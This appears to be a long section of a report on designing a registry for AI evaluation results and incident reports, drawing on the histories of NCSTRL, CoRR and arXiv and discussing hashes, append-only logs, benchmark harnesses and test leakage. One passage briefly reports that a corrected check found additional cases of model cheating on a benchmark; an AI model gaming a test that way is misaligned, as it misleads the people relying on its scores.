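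The team also tried to repair poor records with software. It first wrote separate corrections for each collection, but the mistakes kept changing from one harvest to the next. It then settled for general repairs, such as deleting fields that contained only "no abstract submitted". These made the records tidier but added no information that a reader could search for.

By 2006 the team had concluded that crawling would have to supplement harvesting and in many cases replace it. Most of the library's material was on the open web, where a crawler could reach it.

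### Duplicate entries

Users of the library complained that the same item appeared several times in their results. Several providers had described the same web page, and the search service treated each description as a separate result.

To fix this, the team tried making one entry for each web address, but the index grew from about a million entries to nearly 1.5 million because many records contained more than one address or other identifier. Some providers also gave their home page as the address for a whole set of different items, which this method would have merged into one entry.

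The team settled on two steps. The search service would first put addresses into a standard form, so that a capital letter in the site's name made no difference. It would then compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that is the same for identical files, and merge entries with matching fingerprints. The team had not yet built this second step when Lagoze and colleagues wrote, and it would not merge two versions of a paper that differed by a single comma.

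### Searching AI records

Few companies train frontier models, so a federation of developers would have much less trouble with scale than NCSTRL did. If eight servers each replied 99% of the time, 92% of searches would return complete results. At 99.9% per server, more than 99% would. Live search would work well at these rates, and modern hosting should be more reliable than a neglected departmental machine was in 1997. But adding outside evaluators, incident collections and government bodies could raise the number of servers above 20 and would bring in members with much less money to run them.

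Counting servers also treats them all as equally important. A computer scientist who missed one department's papers on a topic could usually find others, but AI records are harder to replace. Two parties seldom publish results for the same model and benchmark, so when one party's server is down, there is usually no second score to find. A company often has the only detailed account of an incident on its own systems. A search that reaches seven of eight developers may miss every record about the model the reader is asking about.

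The failure may also come just after a serious incident, when many people would search the developer's records at once and the company might have taken some of its systems offline to investigate. This is conjecture, since nobody has run such a registry, but it is a reason to distrust any calculation that assumes failures are random.

Harvesting is therefore the better choice even for a small federation, because the index can still show what it collected before a server went down. The harvest would have to run much more often than the National Science Digital Library's did, because a quarterly harvest would be far too slow for the four-day deadline in the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange. With so few members, a daily harvest should be easy.

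The human work should be manageable too. At 170 messages per provider per year, a registry with 20 members would handle about 3,400 messages a year, compared with roughly 19,000 for the 113 collections the digital library harvested. Developers have plenty of engineers to run a server, but a small evaluator or a volunteer incident collection may be staffed more like the digital library, with part-time workers, and would need help or a shared server.

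Duplicates need different treatment here. A developer, a regulator and a newspaper might each describe the same incident, and comparing addresses or fingerprints would not connect their accounts. Somebody would have to decide that they concern the same event and give it a common identifier. The index should then group the accounts without merging them, so that a reader can see where they disagree. The same applies to evaluations. A reader needs both of the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, even though they might look like a duplicate with a typing error.

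The most useful addition to an AI index would be a plain statement of which sources failed. Suppose a hospital is thinking of using a model and searches for incidents involving it. The search returns four reports from outsiders and none from the developer. The developer may have listed no incidents, its server may have been down, or the index may have rejected a whole batch of its records because one was badly formatted. If the page looks the same in each case, the hospital is likely to take the lack of reports from the developer as good news.

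| Status beside the developer's name | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Harvested today, no matches | The developer has listed nothing that fits the query |
| Last successful harvest on 9 November | Anything the developer has added or changed since then may be missing |
| Some records unreadable | A matching report may exist that the index couldn't process |
| Never connected | The search did not cover this developer |

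The index should also publish the history of these failures. One missed harvest means little, but a server that stops responding for three weeks after each incident is worth asking about, and a reader who searches only once would not see the pattern. Judging by NCSTRL's logs, the registry should probably test each server from several places rather than rely on the owner's figures. These tests would also protect developers, because they could show that a fault lay in the network or the index.

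Finally, the registry could require its members to keep a permanent record of deletions, as OAI-PMH allows. If a developer took down a report, the search results would then list it as withdrawn, with the date, and a reader could ask why.

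## How a report stays available and unaltered

An index can still list a report after the server that held it has closed, but a reader who clicks on the entry will get nothing. Even if the file is available, its owner may have changed it since someone cited it.

### A year of downloads

Nelson and Allen's test of 20 digital libraries is the best evidence from the period on whether documents stayed available. Their script requested 50 documents from each library on each of 161 test days, a total of 8,050 requests per library. They then searched by hand for every document that seemed to be missing, and counted it as lost only if they couldn't find it anywhere. The table shows their results for six of the libraries.

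| Library | Where the documents were | Failed requests | Share of requests | Documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC, a physics laboratory | Central server | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| arXiv | Central archive | 89 | 1.1% | 0 |
| IDEAS, for economics | Separate local servers | 312 | 3.9% | 5 |
| NCSTRL | Members' servers | 2,884 | 36% | 0 |
| PubMed Central, for medicine | Central archive | 3,562 | 44% | 24 |
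| CiteSeer | Central copies of crawled papers | 5,550 | 69% | 0 |

The gap between arXiv and NCSTRL is weaker evidence for the centralised design than it looks, because NCSTRL closed in October 2001, while the script was still running. The closure can't explain the whole gap. Only 30 of the 161 test days fell after 1 October, so even if every request on those days failed, at least 21% of the earlier ones failed too. Some members may have switched off their servers before the official end, however, which would make the working service look worse than it was. At least part of NCSTRL was reachable every day, even after the closure, because some members kept their Dienst servers running. arXiv was completely unreachable on one day, which accounts for 50 of its 89 failures.

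Nelson and Allen listed 38 NCSTRL addresses that no longer worked and found all of the documents elsewhere, some in the new NCSTRL and others in libraries that had copied them or on the departments' own servers. Two of the 38 addresses were for the same CoRR paper, one at Los Alamos and one at Cornell. That paper belonged to arXiv, which lost none of its 50 test documents. A reader with only the Dienst address might have concluded that the paper was gone.

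Centralised services failed too. CiteSeer changed the form of its addresses in March 2001. Its 5,550 failures equal 50 documents times the 111 test days from 18 March onwards, so no request failed before that date and every request failed from then on. All 50 papers were still in the collection under new addresses. In the twelve days before 18 March, the old addresses returned a page of about 11,000 bytes, presumably a notice of the change, which the script did not count as a failure.

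The US National Library of Medicine's PubMed Central changed its addresses in July 2001. Nelson and Allen worked out the new form but still couldn't find 24 of the 50 papers. Those 24 make up most of the 31 documents they counted as lost across all 20 libraries. PubMed Central may have removed or renumbered them, or they may have been only temporarily unavailable.

CiteSeer, PubMed Central and NCSTRL account for 71% of the failures in the test, and each changed its addresses or closed its old service during the year. Readers mostly lost access when somebody reorganised a system, which can happen under either design. arXiv also had advantages unrelated to centralisation. Halpern mentions its full-time staff, frequent backups and 15 mirror sites, which held copies in other countries. But a national library backed PubMed Central, so resources alone don't keep addresses working.

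The test shows much less about whether documents stayed the same, because the script recorded only how many bytes it received. A correction from 70.7% to 70.6%, for example, would not have changed the size of an uncompressed file. Sizes differed from the starting size by more than a kilobyte in 5% of requests. Some of the changes at arXiv happened because authors posted revisions under the same number, which arXiv allows.

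### CoRR's rules on versions and withdrawal

CoRR's founders expected papers to stay permanently. An author could post a new version at any time, but could remove the old one only within 24 hours of submitting it. CoRR dated every version and showed readers the latest, with links to the earlier ones. Halpern wanted old versions kept out of fairness to other authors. If a researcher could swap in a stronger version of a paper after someone else had improved on its results, the second researcher would look foolish, and readers couldn't see what there had been to improve.

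One critic thought the 24-hour limit would encourage people to submit immature work. Halpern, in *A response to the commentaries on CoRR*, replied that the rule was meant to do the opposite, since an early draft would stay in the archive as "an embarrassing reminder". The evidence for this was anecdotal, though physicists who used arXiv posted relatively few versions of each paper.

The one exception was that CoRR would withdraw a paper at the author's request if a publisher insisted, since some publishers would not accept a paper that was already online. Halpern did not expect this to matter much in computer science, because all six major publishers consulted allowed preprints to stay on public repositories.

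Dated versions would suit an AI registry with little change. A company that chose a model in February because of a test score needs to be able to see the February report, even if the developer corrected the score in March.

The deterrent is harder to transfer. The prospect of a permanent record might make a developer check its test results more carefully before filing them. But the first report of an incident has to be filed early, so parts of it will probably be wrong, and a developer that fears embarrassment may wait to file until it is sure. The registry could reduce this problem by marking first reports as preliminary and expecting corrections.

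The registry would also need exceptions, for instance when a report turns out to contain personal data or instructions that criminals could use. Under CoRR's exception, the author asked for the withdrawal and lost readers as a result. But a developer could gain from having an AI report removed, so somebody else should decide. The registry should keep the entry and add the date of the removal and the reason for it. CogPrints, another archive in Nelson and Allen's test, had removed three papers and left links to later versions of two. It gave no explanation for the third, and Nelson and Allen couldn't tell whether its removal was an accident.

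### Files that depend on old software

A document can survive intact and still become hard to use as formats change. CoRR therefore preferred TeX source, the text and typesetting commands that software turns into finished pages, because CoRR could convert it to new formats later. Authors complained bitterly, worried about plagiarism and about readers finding private comments in the files, so CoRR let them hide the source from readers while it kept a copy. Halpern admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to changing formats. The hope was that arXiv held so many papers that somebody would always write the conversion software.

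Berkeley had the opposite experience with its scanned reports. The page images were safe, but the links between them still depended on Dienst. Garey Mills, who looked after the reports, had kept them usable by pointing the catalogue entries at saved Dienst pages. In 2002 he asked whether other sites had just bundled their images for people to download.

Detailed AI test results could become unreadable if they open only in the program that produced them. A registry could also ask for a plain text copy, which would be easy to supply when the test is new but perhaps impossible ten years later.

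### AI documents that changed or disappeared

Developers revise system cards after publishing them, and some keep good records of the revisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a dated list of changes. In February, Anthropic lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also lowered another from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved check had found three more cases of cheating. In March, the same kind of check lowered the best single-agent score on a web search test from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic also left an earlier copy, with changes only up to 10 February, at a separate web address.

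Corrections can change a report's wording as well as its numbers. On 3 June, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and a limit on them can affect how well it performs.

A list of changes doesn't always let the reader recover the old text. On 11 June Anthropic (2026) revised the card for Claude Fable 5 because it had changed a safeguard against using the model to develop other frontier models. It rewrote the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about how models behaved with the earlier safeguard. The list records the removal but not what the footnote said, so a reader would need an older copy of the card to read it.

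Records of changes to safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, are less complete. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the public versions from twelve developers line by line. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, which together made 392 changes to what developers had committed to do. For 30% of these changes, the explanation did not mention even the general kind of commitment. For another 34%, it mentioned the kind of commitment but not what had changed or in which direction. Explanations were less likely to clearly identify a weakened commitment than a strengthened one, although both were about equally likely to go unmentioned.

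These percentages are uncertain because language models helped classify the changes and ran the repeat checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. The models' judgements of whether an explanation was clear enough also differed fairly often. The individual cases are easier to judge because Zhu quotes the old and new wording.

In nine cases a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of these replacements only fixed things like spelling and layout, but Meta's was more serious. Its February 2025 framework and the text that replaced it in March were both labelled version 1.1, so two people could quote version 1.1 accurately and disagree about what Meta had promised. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones, and it changed the condition under which Meta would not release a model.

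Zhu also found that three earlier versions of another Anthropic document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, were no longer on the portal that hosted them. The July 2026 version lists what changed in each, but outsiders couldn't check the list against the texts.

A record of a change can exist but be easy to miss. In 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised a change to Anthropic's plans for its more capable models. The journalist later added that Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change but did link to a PDF that discussed it. That PDF was a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu tested one redline in full and found that it showed all five important changes, while the written summaries left two unclear.

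Whole evaluation sites have also closed. Papers with Code, which had linked machine learning papers to their code and test results since 2018, shut down in July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes its historical benchmark tables and links as not fully recoverable, while Coursera reports that the data is still publicly available. Both could be right if the surviving files hold less than the site did, or if nobody has rebuilt the pages that made them useful. Hugging Face offered to continue the work, but it accepts results only for models publicly available on its own site, which excludes many frontier models.

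Hugging Face had meanwhile retired its own Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models. On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw announced on the site that it was "completed, retired, dead". *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts that the company had re-scored 3,751 entries that February because its software had been rejecting correct mathematical answers over their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places, so a ranking quoted in January could be badly out of date by March.

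A leaderboard can close without losing its results. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* keeps the results from the leaderboard's first version as datasets that anyone can download. Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would stop taking submissions in mid-May 2025 but planned to keep showing past results.

### Identifiers and independent copies

A persistent identifier would have dealt with CiteSeer's failures, because the papers still existed and only their addresses had changed. But an identifier helps only if readers use it. NCSTRL gave its documents handles, yet the links that Nelson and Allen collected from it were ordinary web addresses that named a particular server. Somebody also has to update a document's recorded location whenever it moves.

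An AI registry should give every version of a report its own identifier, so that readers can cite either the report's whole history or one exact text. The registry would have to assign the identifiers itself, because a developer can give two versions the same number, as Meta did with version 1.1.

Identifiers can't bring back a document that no longer exists anywhere, so the registry also needs copies. Mirrors like arXiv's protect well against a broken disk or a fire, but less well against deletion by the owner, who can remove the document from the mirrors too. To guard against deletion by the owner, a copy has to belong to someone who doesn't take instructions from the owner.

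Nelson and Allen found two reports in the New Zealand Digital Library that had come from a machine at Virginia Tech that was no longer on the Internet, but the library had kept its own page images of both. For AI documents, Zhu got fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on the group's Watchtower, which tracks changes to particular companies' safety policies.

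These collections have gaps. A program that visits a page once a week can miss a version that was up for only three days, and it may not reach files behind a login. A registry could avoid these gaps by requiring each developer to deposit every version with at least two outside bodies when publishing it.

If two copies differ, readers still need a way to tell which is the original, especially if one comes from a critic of the company.

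### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a code that serves as a file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

A developer could compute the hash of its report and send the hash to the registry, which would publish it with the date. Years later, anyone with a copy of the report could compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, the copy is exactly the file the developer registered, no matter who kept it in the meantime.

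If the hashes don't match, the reader knows that the text has changed but not whether the change matters. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that stores versions of company documents with their hashes, compared two copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 system card from July. It counted changes in 251 sentences, many of them to spacing, punctuation or page breaks, and found no apparent change to the safety findings. The hashes would have differed just as completely if Anthropic had reversed a conclusion. Somebody has to compare the texts to find out whether a change matters, so the old version must still exist.

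A developer can also publish the hash of a confidential report without releasing the report itself. If a regulator later obtains the report, it can check that nobody has rewritten it. Reuel and colleagues' reporting template mentions hashes of unpublished preregistrations, which are test plans that researchers commit to before they start. If a report contained only "passed" or "failed", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so the developer should add a long random string to a short report before hashing it, and keep the string with the report.

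A hash is of little use if the developer can replace it along with the file. It needs to be stored where nobody, including the people who run the registry, can change old entries without being noticed.

### Append-only logs and Certificate Transparency

An append-only log is a list that people can add to but can't alter without being caught. It usually relies on a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash.

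If a log has four records, A, B, C and D, the operator's software hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q. It then hashes p and q together to get the root, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing any record would change the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the reader d and p. The reader hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the published root, C is in the log. The reader doesn't need to see the other three records. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so four records need two hashes and eight need three. Proving that one record is among a million (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

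The operator can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose four more records arrive, and their combined hash is s. The new root is then the hash of the old root and s. Anyone who kept the old root can ask for s, hash the two together, and compare the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or dropped record A, the two would not match. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

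Certificate Transparency is a working example of such a log, with competing companies as its contributors. A browser relies on a certificate to show that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Many companies issue these certificates, and a mistake by one can let a fraudster pose as the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how issuers submit their certificates to public logs and get back a signed, dated receipt. The bank can then watch the logs for certificates it never asked for.

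The logs make a bad certificate much easier to discover, though they do not stop an issuer from making one. Issuers have a strong reason to take part, because the designers intended browsers to refuse any certificate without a receipt. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates.

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave the solution to other work and advise treating each log as a trusted third party. This should be easier to manage in an AI registry because it would have few members. If every developer, evaluator and regulator kept the root published each day and compared it with the others' copies, they would soon discover if there were two versions.

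But an AI registry would have no equivalent of the browser, which checks for a receipt automatically. Regulators or customers could decide to ignore test results that lack a receipt, which would give developers a reason to register the results they want to use. It would not give them a reason to register bad results, because they never have to show those to anyone. A fraudster, by contrast, has to show a false certificate to somebody for it to be of any use, and the missing receipt then exposes it.

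### What a hash cannot show

Suppose a developer's tests find that a model gives harmful answers 12% of the time, but the developer reports 2%. If the developer registers the report's hash, every later check will succeed, because the checks show only that the report hasn't changed since it was filed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, makes the same objection to recording AI outputs on blockchains, which are also append-only. It says that a record of a model's answer to a question "does little to establish the trustworthiness" of the answer. The log would still have some value if the true figure came out, because the developer could not claim to have reported it all along.

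Special hardware can close part of the gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using a protected part of a processor to run an AI model that scores grant applications. The hardware signs a record of the model, scoring rules and instructions it loaded, and the operator adds this record to an append-only log with a hash of the output. An applicant could then verify that the approved model produced the score, but not that the score was fair. The same method might stop a developer from testing one model and reporting the results under another's name, but it would not detect a badly designed test.

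Omissions are harder still to detect, because a log holds only what developers register. Registering the test plan first would help, because readers could then see if a developer planned forty tests but reported only thirty. The template from Reuel and colleagues also includes a question about whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model and did not report it. But a developer could run all forty tests in private and then register a plan for only the thirty that went well. Finding the other ten would require access to the developer's computers or staff.

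## How an evaluation result is recorded

CoRR could catalogue a paper by author, title, date and subject because the entry only had to lead readers to the paper, where they could see how the authors had reached their results. People often copy test scores into rankings, advertisements and news stories without the accompanying reports, so a registry's entry for a score also has to include the conditions of the test. The EvalEval Coalition, the group of researchers behind Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, points out that readers can learn very little from "Model X scores 87% on MMLU" by itself.

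### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. It also scored 70.3%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and win in as few moves as it can. The score compares its number of moves with a human baseline, so a model that finished every game but took many more moves than the baseline would not get 100%.

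The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tests models with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model each task and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% without naming a harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the 100% to the Provider Adapter harness and the 70.3% to the Standard harness.

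OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of dropping its oldest messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

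The harness can change which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in Faisal's results on the Standard harness, but Astra leads by 100% to 97.72% in ARC Prize's table.

ARC Prize published more detail on GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI released in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six reasoning levels, which control how much it thinks before it acts.

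| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The foundation's summary and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* both compare 62.7% with 99.9%, but the first figure comes from the "max" level and the second from "high". When the levels match, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high".

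Both harnesses give valid scores, but ARC Prize treats them as measuring different things. One shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the second kind of test because it matches how people use its products. That is reasonable advice for a customer, but a researcher comparing models from several companies has more use for the common harness. In a test of dangerous abilities, the best setup a capable attacker could build matters most, because a weak harness can make a model look safer than it is. A registry should keep every such score, with its harness and reasoning level attached.

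### What a record needs

A record has to identify the exact release of the model, because one product name can cover more than one release. ARC Prize's table lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice. The September release scored 72.9% on the older ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and an October release with "1017" added to its name scored 78.1%. A company that quoted 78.1% while running the September release would be quoting a different model's score. The table also has a single line for "GPT-6.2 (Astra · Sol)", so two models share one score.

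Testers should also record whether the model's safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse dangerous requests, were on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test with them off measures what somebody could get after bypassing them or stealing the model. If one model refuses all 100 questions about making a toxin and another answers them all wrong, both score zero, but only the second result suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. Safeguards can also change after release, as one did on Claude Fable 5 in June, so a result applies only to the safeguards in force during the test.

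Prompts and tools can affect an evaluation result as much as the model does. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize switches off extra tools such as web search by default and promises to declare any exception in public settings files. In a separate experiment, it let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize advises readers to treat those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

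The record should also state how much computing the tester allowed, because cost alone is a poor guide to this. On the Standard harness, the GPT-6 Astra run with reasoning switched off cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run with reasoning set to "max". Cost is still worth recording, partly because it lets readers check whether a tester followed its own rules. ARC Prize's policy page caps evaluations at $10,000 per run, yet all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than $17,000. The page may be out of date.

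The number of attempts can change a score just as much. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 10% of single tries therefore has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Two testers could correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without being caught.

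Readers need the number of tasks to judge how far chance might have affected a score. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* includes a score of 0.03846 for a Grok model on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The model would get this score, which is 1/26 rounded, by solving either one of 26 tasks or ten of 260. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 0.7% to 19% in the first case and from about 2% to 7% in the second.

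Small safety tests can miss rare harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 questions, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. So a clean result on 100 questions can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%.

These calculations cover only the chance variation from testing on a limited number of tasks. A model's score can also vary between runs of the same test, and ARC Prize uses a single run. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little, but one run at each level isn't enough to tell whether a little reasoning lowers the score or one of the runs was unusual. Technical faults can also make scores harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks a model didn't finish as wrong, so a record should give the number of tasks the model finished as well as the number in the test.

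The record should name whoever ran the test and whoever paid for it, who may be different, so that readers can take the funding into account. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, accepts money and free computing credits from AI companies. It publishes its donors' names, and its policy is that donors have no influence over what it tests or when it publishes.

Recording both the test date and the publication date is useful because the model or its safeguards may have changed in between. The tester should also list what it has withheld and why. The foundation's policy has a good rule for this. If the foundation leaves out a reasoning level, for example because the connection to the model kept timing out, it will name the level and explain why.

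### A sample record

Here is how one of the September results might look in a registry, using what the foundation's announcement, results table and testing policy disclose.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, reasoning level "high" |
| Safeguards | No information |
| Test | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set |
| Number of tasks | No information |
| Harness and tools | Provider Adapter, with reasoning kept between requests and long conversations compacted; no extra tools by default |
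| Runs and cost | One run, $18,817 |
| Score | 99.9%, based on the number of moves compared with people |
| Uncertainty | No information |
| Tester | ARC Prize Foundation |
| Who paid | No information for this run; AI companies are among the foundation's donors |
| Date | In the results table under 2 September 2026; no date for the run itself |
| Withheld | The games, and the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to the tester |

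The foundation publishes its testing software and rules, but several entries are still blank or partial. A blank entry for safeguards may not matter much in a puzzle game, but in a test of biological knowledge it would make the score very hard to interpret.

### Formats and collections

Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026, has the broadest coverage. It converts scores from leaderboards, papers and evaluators' own test runs into the common format that Batzner and colleagues describe. The entry for the Grok model lists Arcadia Impact as a third-party tester and gives the testing software and its version number. These details are enough to trace the result, but a single score for a whole test doesn't show which questions the model got wrong.

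The format is still developing. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of version 0.2.2, one reviewer asked how to enter a system in which one model passes work to others, and was told that this would come later. Another reviewer pointed out that nothing in the format marks a score as the overall score for a suite of tests, so a reader could mistake an average over many tests for the result of one.

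Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, logs the settings of each run and, for each task, the prompt, the model's replies, any use of tools and the score. The log stays with whoever ran the test unless they publish it. Epoch AI, a research group, has a benchmark hub that combines scores from its own tests with scores that others have reported, and it has published logs for some of its own runs. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what developers should explain when they report such a test, but it doesn't hold results.

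Each entry in OpenEval holds one question, the models' responses to it and statistics about them. The ARC Prize Foundation also publishes raw results, including models' outputs, times, costs and scores on each task, but only for its public tasks.

The models' raw answers are worth keeping because people find mistakes in tests later, as Hugging Face did with its leaderboard. Anyone can re-score saved answers with a corrected marking program, but if only the totals were kept, somebody has to repeat the whole test, which may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model.

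### CoRR's two classifications

CoRR's founders also had to decide how much to ask of contributors. They wanted each paper to have a subject, and the ACM already had a stable classification of the whole field, refined over many years. But it didn't fit the areas computer scientists were then working in, and Halpern and Lagoze write that finding moderators for its major topics seemed hard.

The committee decided to use two classification systems. Authors chose one of 33 new subject areas, which CoRR could add to, divide or delete as the field changed, and then one of about 100 headings from the ACM scheme. Readers could search by either. The mathematicians who organised their own part of arXiv had a similar choice but used only a new list.

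A registry of evaluations would have good reason to copy the double system, because benchmarks go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, a model scored 100% on it in November, and Faisal reports that its successor is due early in 2027. The registry could have a short list of headings that rarely changes, such as biology and cyberattacks, and a second list of benchmarks and their versions that changes as needed. Someone searching in 2036 could then find the cyberattack tests of 2026 without knowing their names.

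CoRR let authors classify their own papers, since Halpern thought that paying librarians to do it would be far too expensive. This was fairly safe because authors wanted their papers to appear where colleagues would look. A developer with a poor evaluation result might prefer to file it under an obscure heading, so the registry's staff should be able to move a record.

### The dispute over source files

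CoRR's demand for source files caused more trouble. Authors who had written a paper in TeX had to submit the source, and CoRR rejected PostScript or PDF files made from it. They also had to include the figures, the bibliography and any typesetting commands they had defined. If one was missing, the software sent the paper back. Halpern had anecdotal evidence that a first submission could easily take over 45 minutes and be "a very frustrating experience", partly because of a poor user interface.

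CoRR let authors hide the source and offered two scripts, one that collected the necessary files and another that removed private comments. Readers rarely downloaded the source anyway. Physicists had been submitting theirs for years, so Halpern suspected that the resistance to submitting source was partly cultural and might fade.

Halpern doesn't estimate how many authors gave up. CoRR's later success suggests that the rule didn't deter too many of them, but a computer scientist who spent the 45 minutes gained readers. An evaluator that has already published a score on its own website gains much less from filing the full log with a registry. NCSTRL's history also suggests that requirements reduce participation, since UCSTRI covered far more sites than WATERS or Dienst by requiring no work from them.

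Richer deposits stay useful for longer because later users can convert, correct and re-score them, but they discourage contributors. The sensible compromise is to require a short record like the one above and ask for raw results separately. NCSTRL made a similar compromise with its Standard and Lite memberships. The registry should mark which scores are supported by raw results, so that readers can give those more weight.

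### How far automation helps

Software could remove most of this burden. When a test finishes, the testing program already has the model's name, the prompts, the settings, the number of tasks and the score, so it could write the record itself. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes how to send a record on to Hugging Face, where the score appears on the model's page with a link back to the full record. Contributors then reach a wider audience for very little extra work, which is what attracted authors to NCSTRL.

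Automation therefore deals fairly well with the complaint about time, but it doesn't help with facts that the software never had. A testing program has no information about who paid, or whether the tester ran the same test five times last week and kept the best result. An outsider who reaches a model over the Internet may not know which filters the developer has switched on, or whether it replaced the model overnight. A person has to find these things out or enter "unknown". Cleaning up the records afterwards won't fill the gaps, as the National Science Digital Library found.

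Automatic export could also strengthen the complaint about privacy. The private comments in a TeX file might embarrass an author, but a full test log could contain confidential prompts, customers' data or details of a company's internal systems. Testers would need to review each log before releasing it, which would use up some of the time saved by automatic export.

Testers can't always supply a complete record, even when they are willing. The Provider Adapter harness preserves GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in a form that the ARC Prize Foundation can't read, so the fullest log the foundation could deposit would include every move in a game but not the reasoning behind it.

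### When publishing a test spoils it

Unlike a paper, a test can become less useful after thousands of people have read it. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the web. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may learn them during training and later get a high score by recalling the answers.

The ARC Prize Foundation protects its tasks by dividing them into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are sent to developers' servers during a test, and the foundation requires every company to agree not to keep them, although it accepts that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted people have access to the private tasks. The foundation reports record scores only on the semi-private and private sets (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so outsiders can examine a model's answers in detail only on the public tasks, which count least.

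The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Models are more likely to have seen the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may be leaking. This check becomes less useful as models improve, because when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, the gap closes whether or not anything has leaked.

A registry could ask testers to deposit a hash of the closed questions at the time of the test and to release the questions and the models' answers when the benchmark retires. Readers could then confirm that these were the original questions and mark the answers again. The foundation releases a new version roughly once a year, so readers may not have to wait long for its questions. Some tests could never be released, because a set of questions and correct answers about biological weapons, for example,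 could help somebody make one.

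## How an incident is defined, reported and counted

A tester decides in advance when an evaluation begins and what to record, but people often start reporting an incident before they know what happened. Several people may also report the same incident without knowing about each other. A registry therefore needs a rule for what counts as an incident and a way to tell when two reports describe the same one. Existing databases and laws differ on both.

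### Three public collections

Members of the public send reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group those about the same event under one numbered incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find events in the news for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public.

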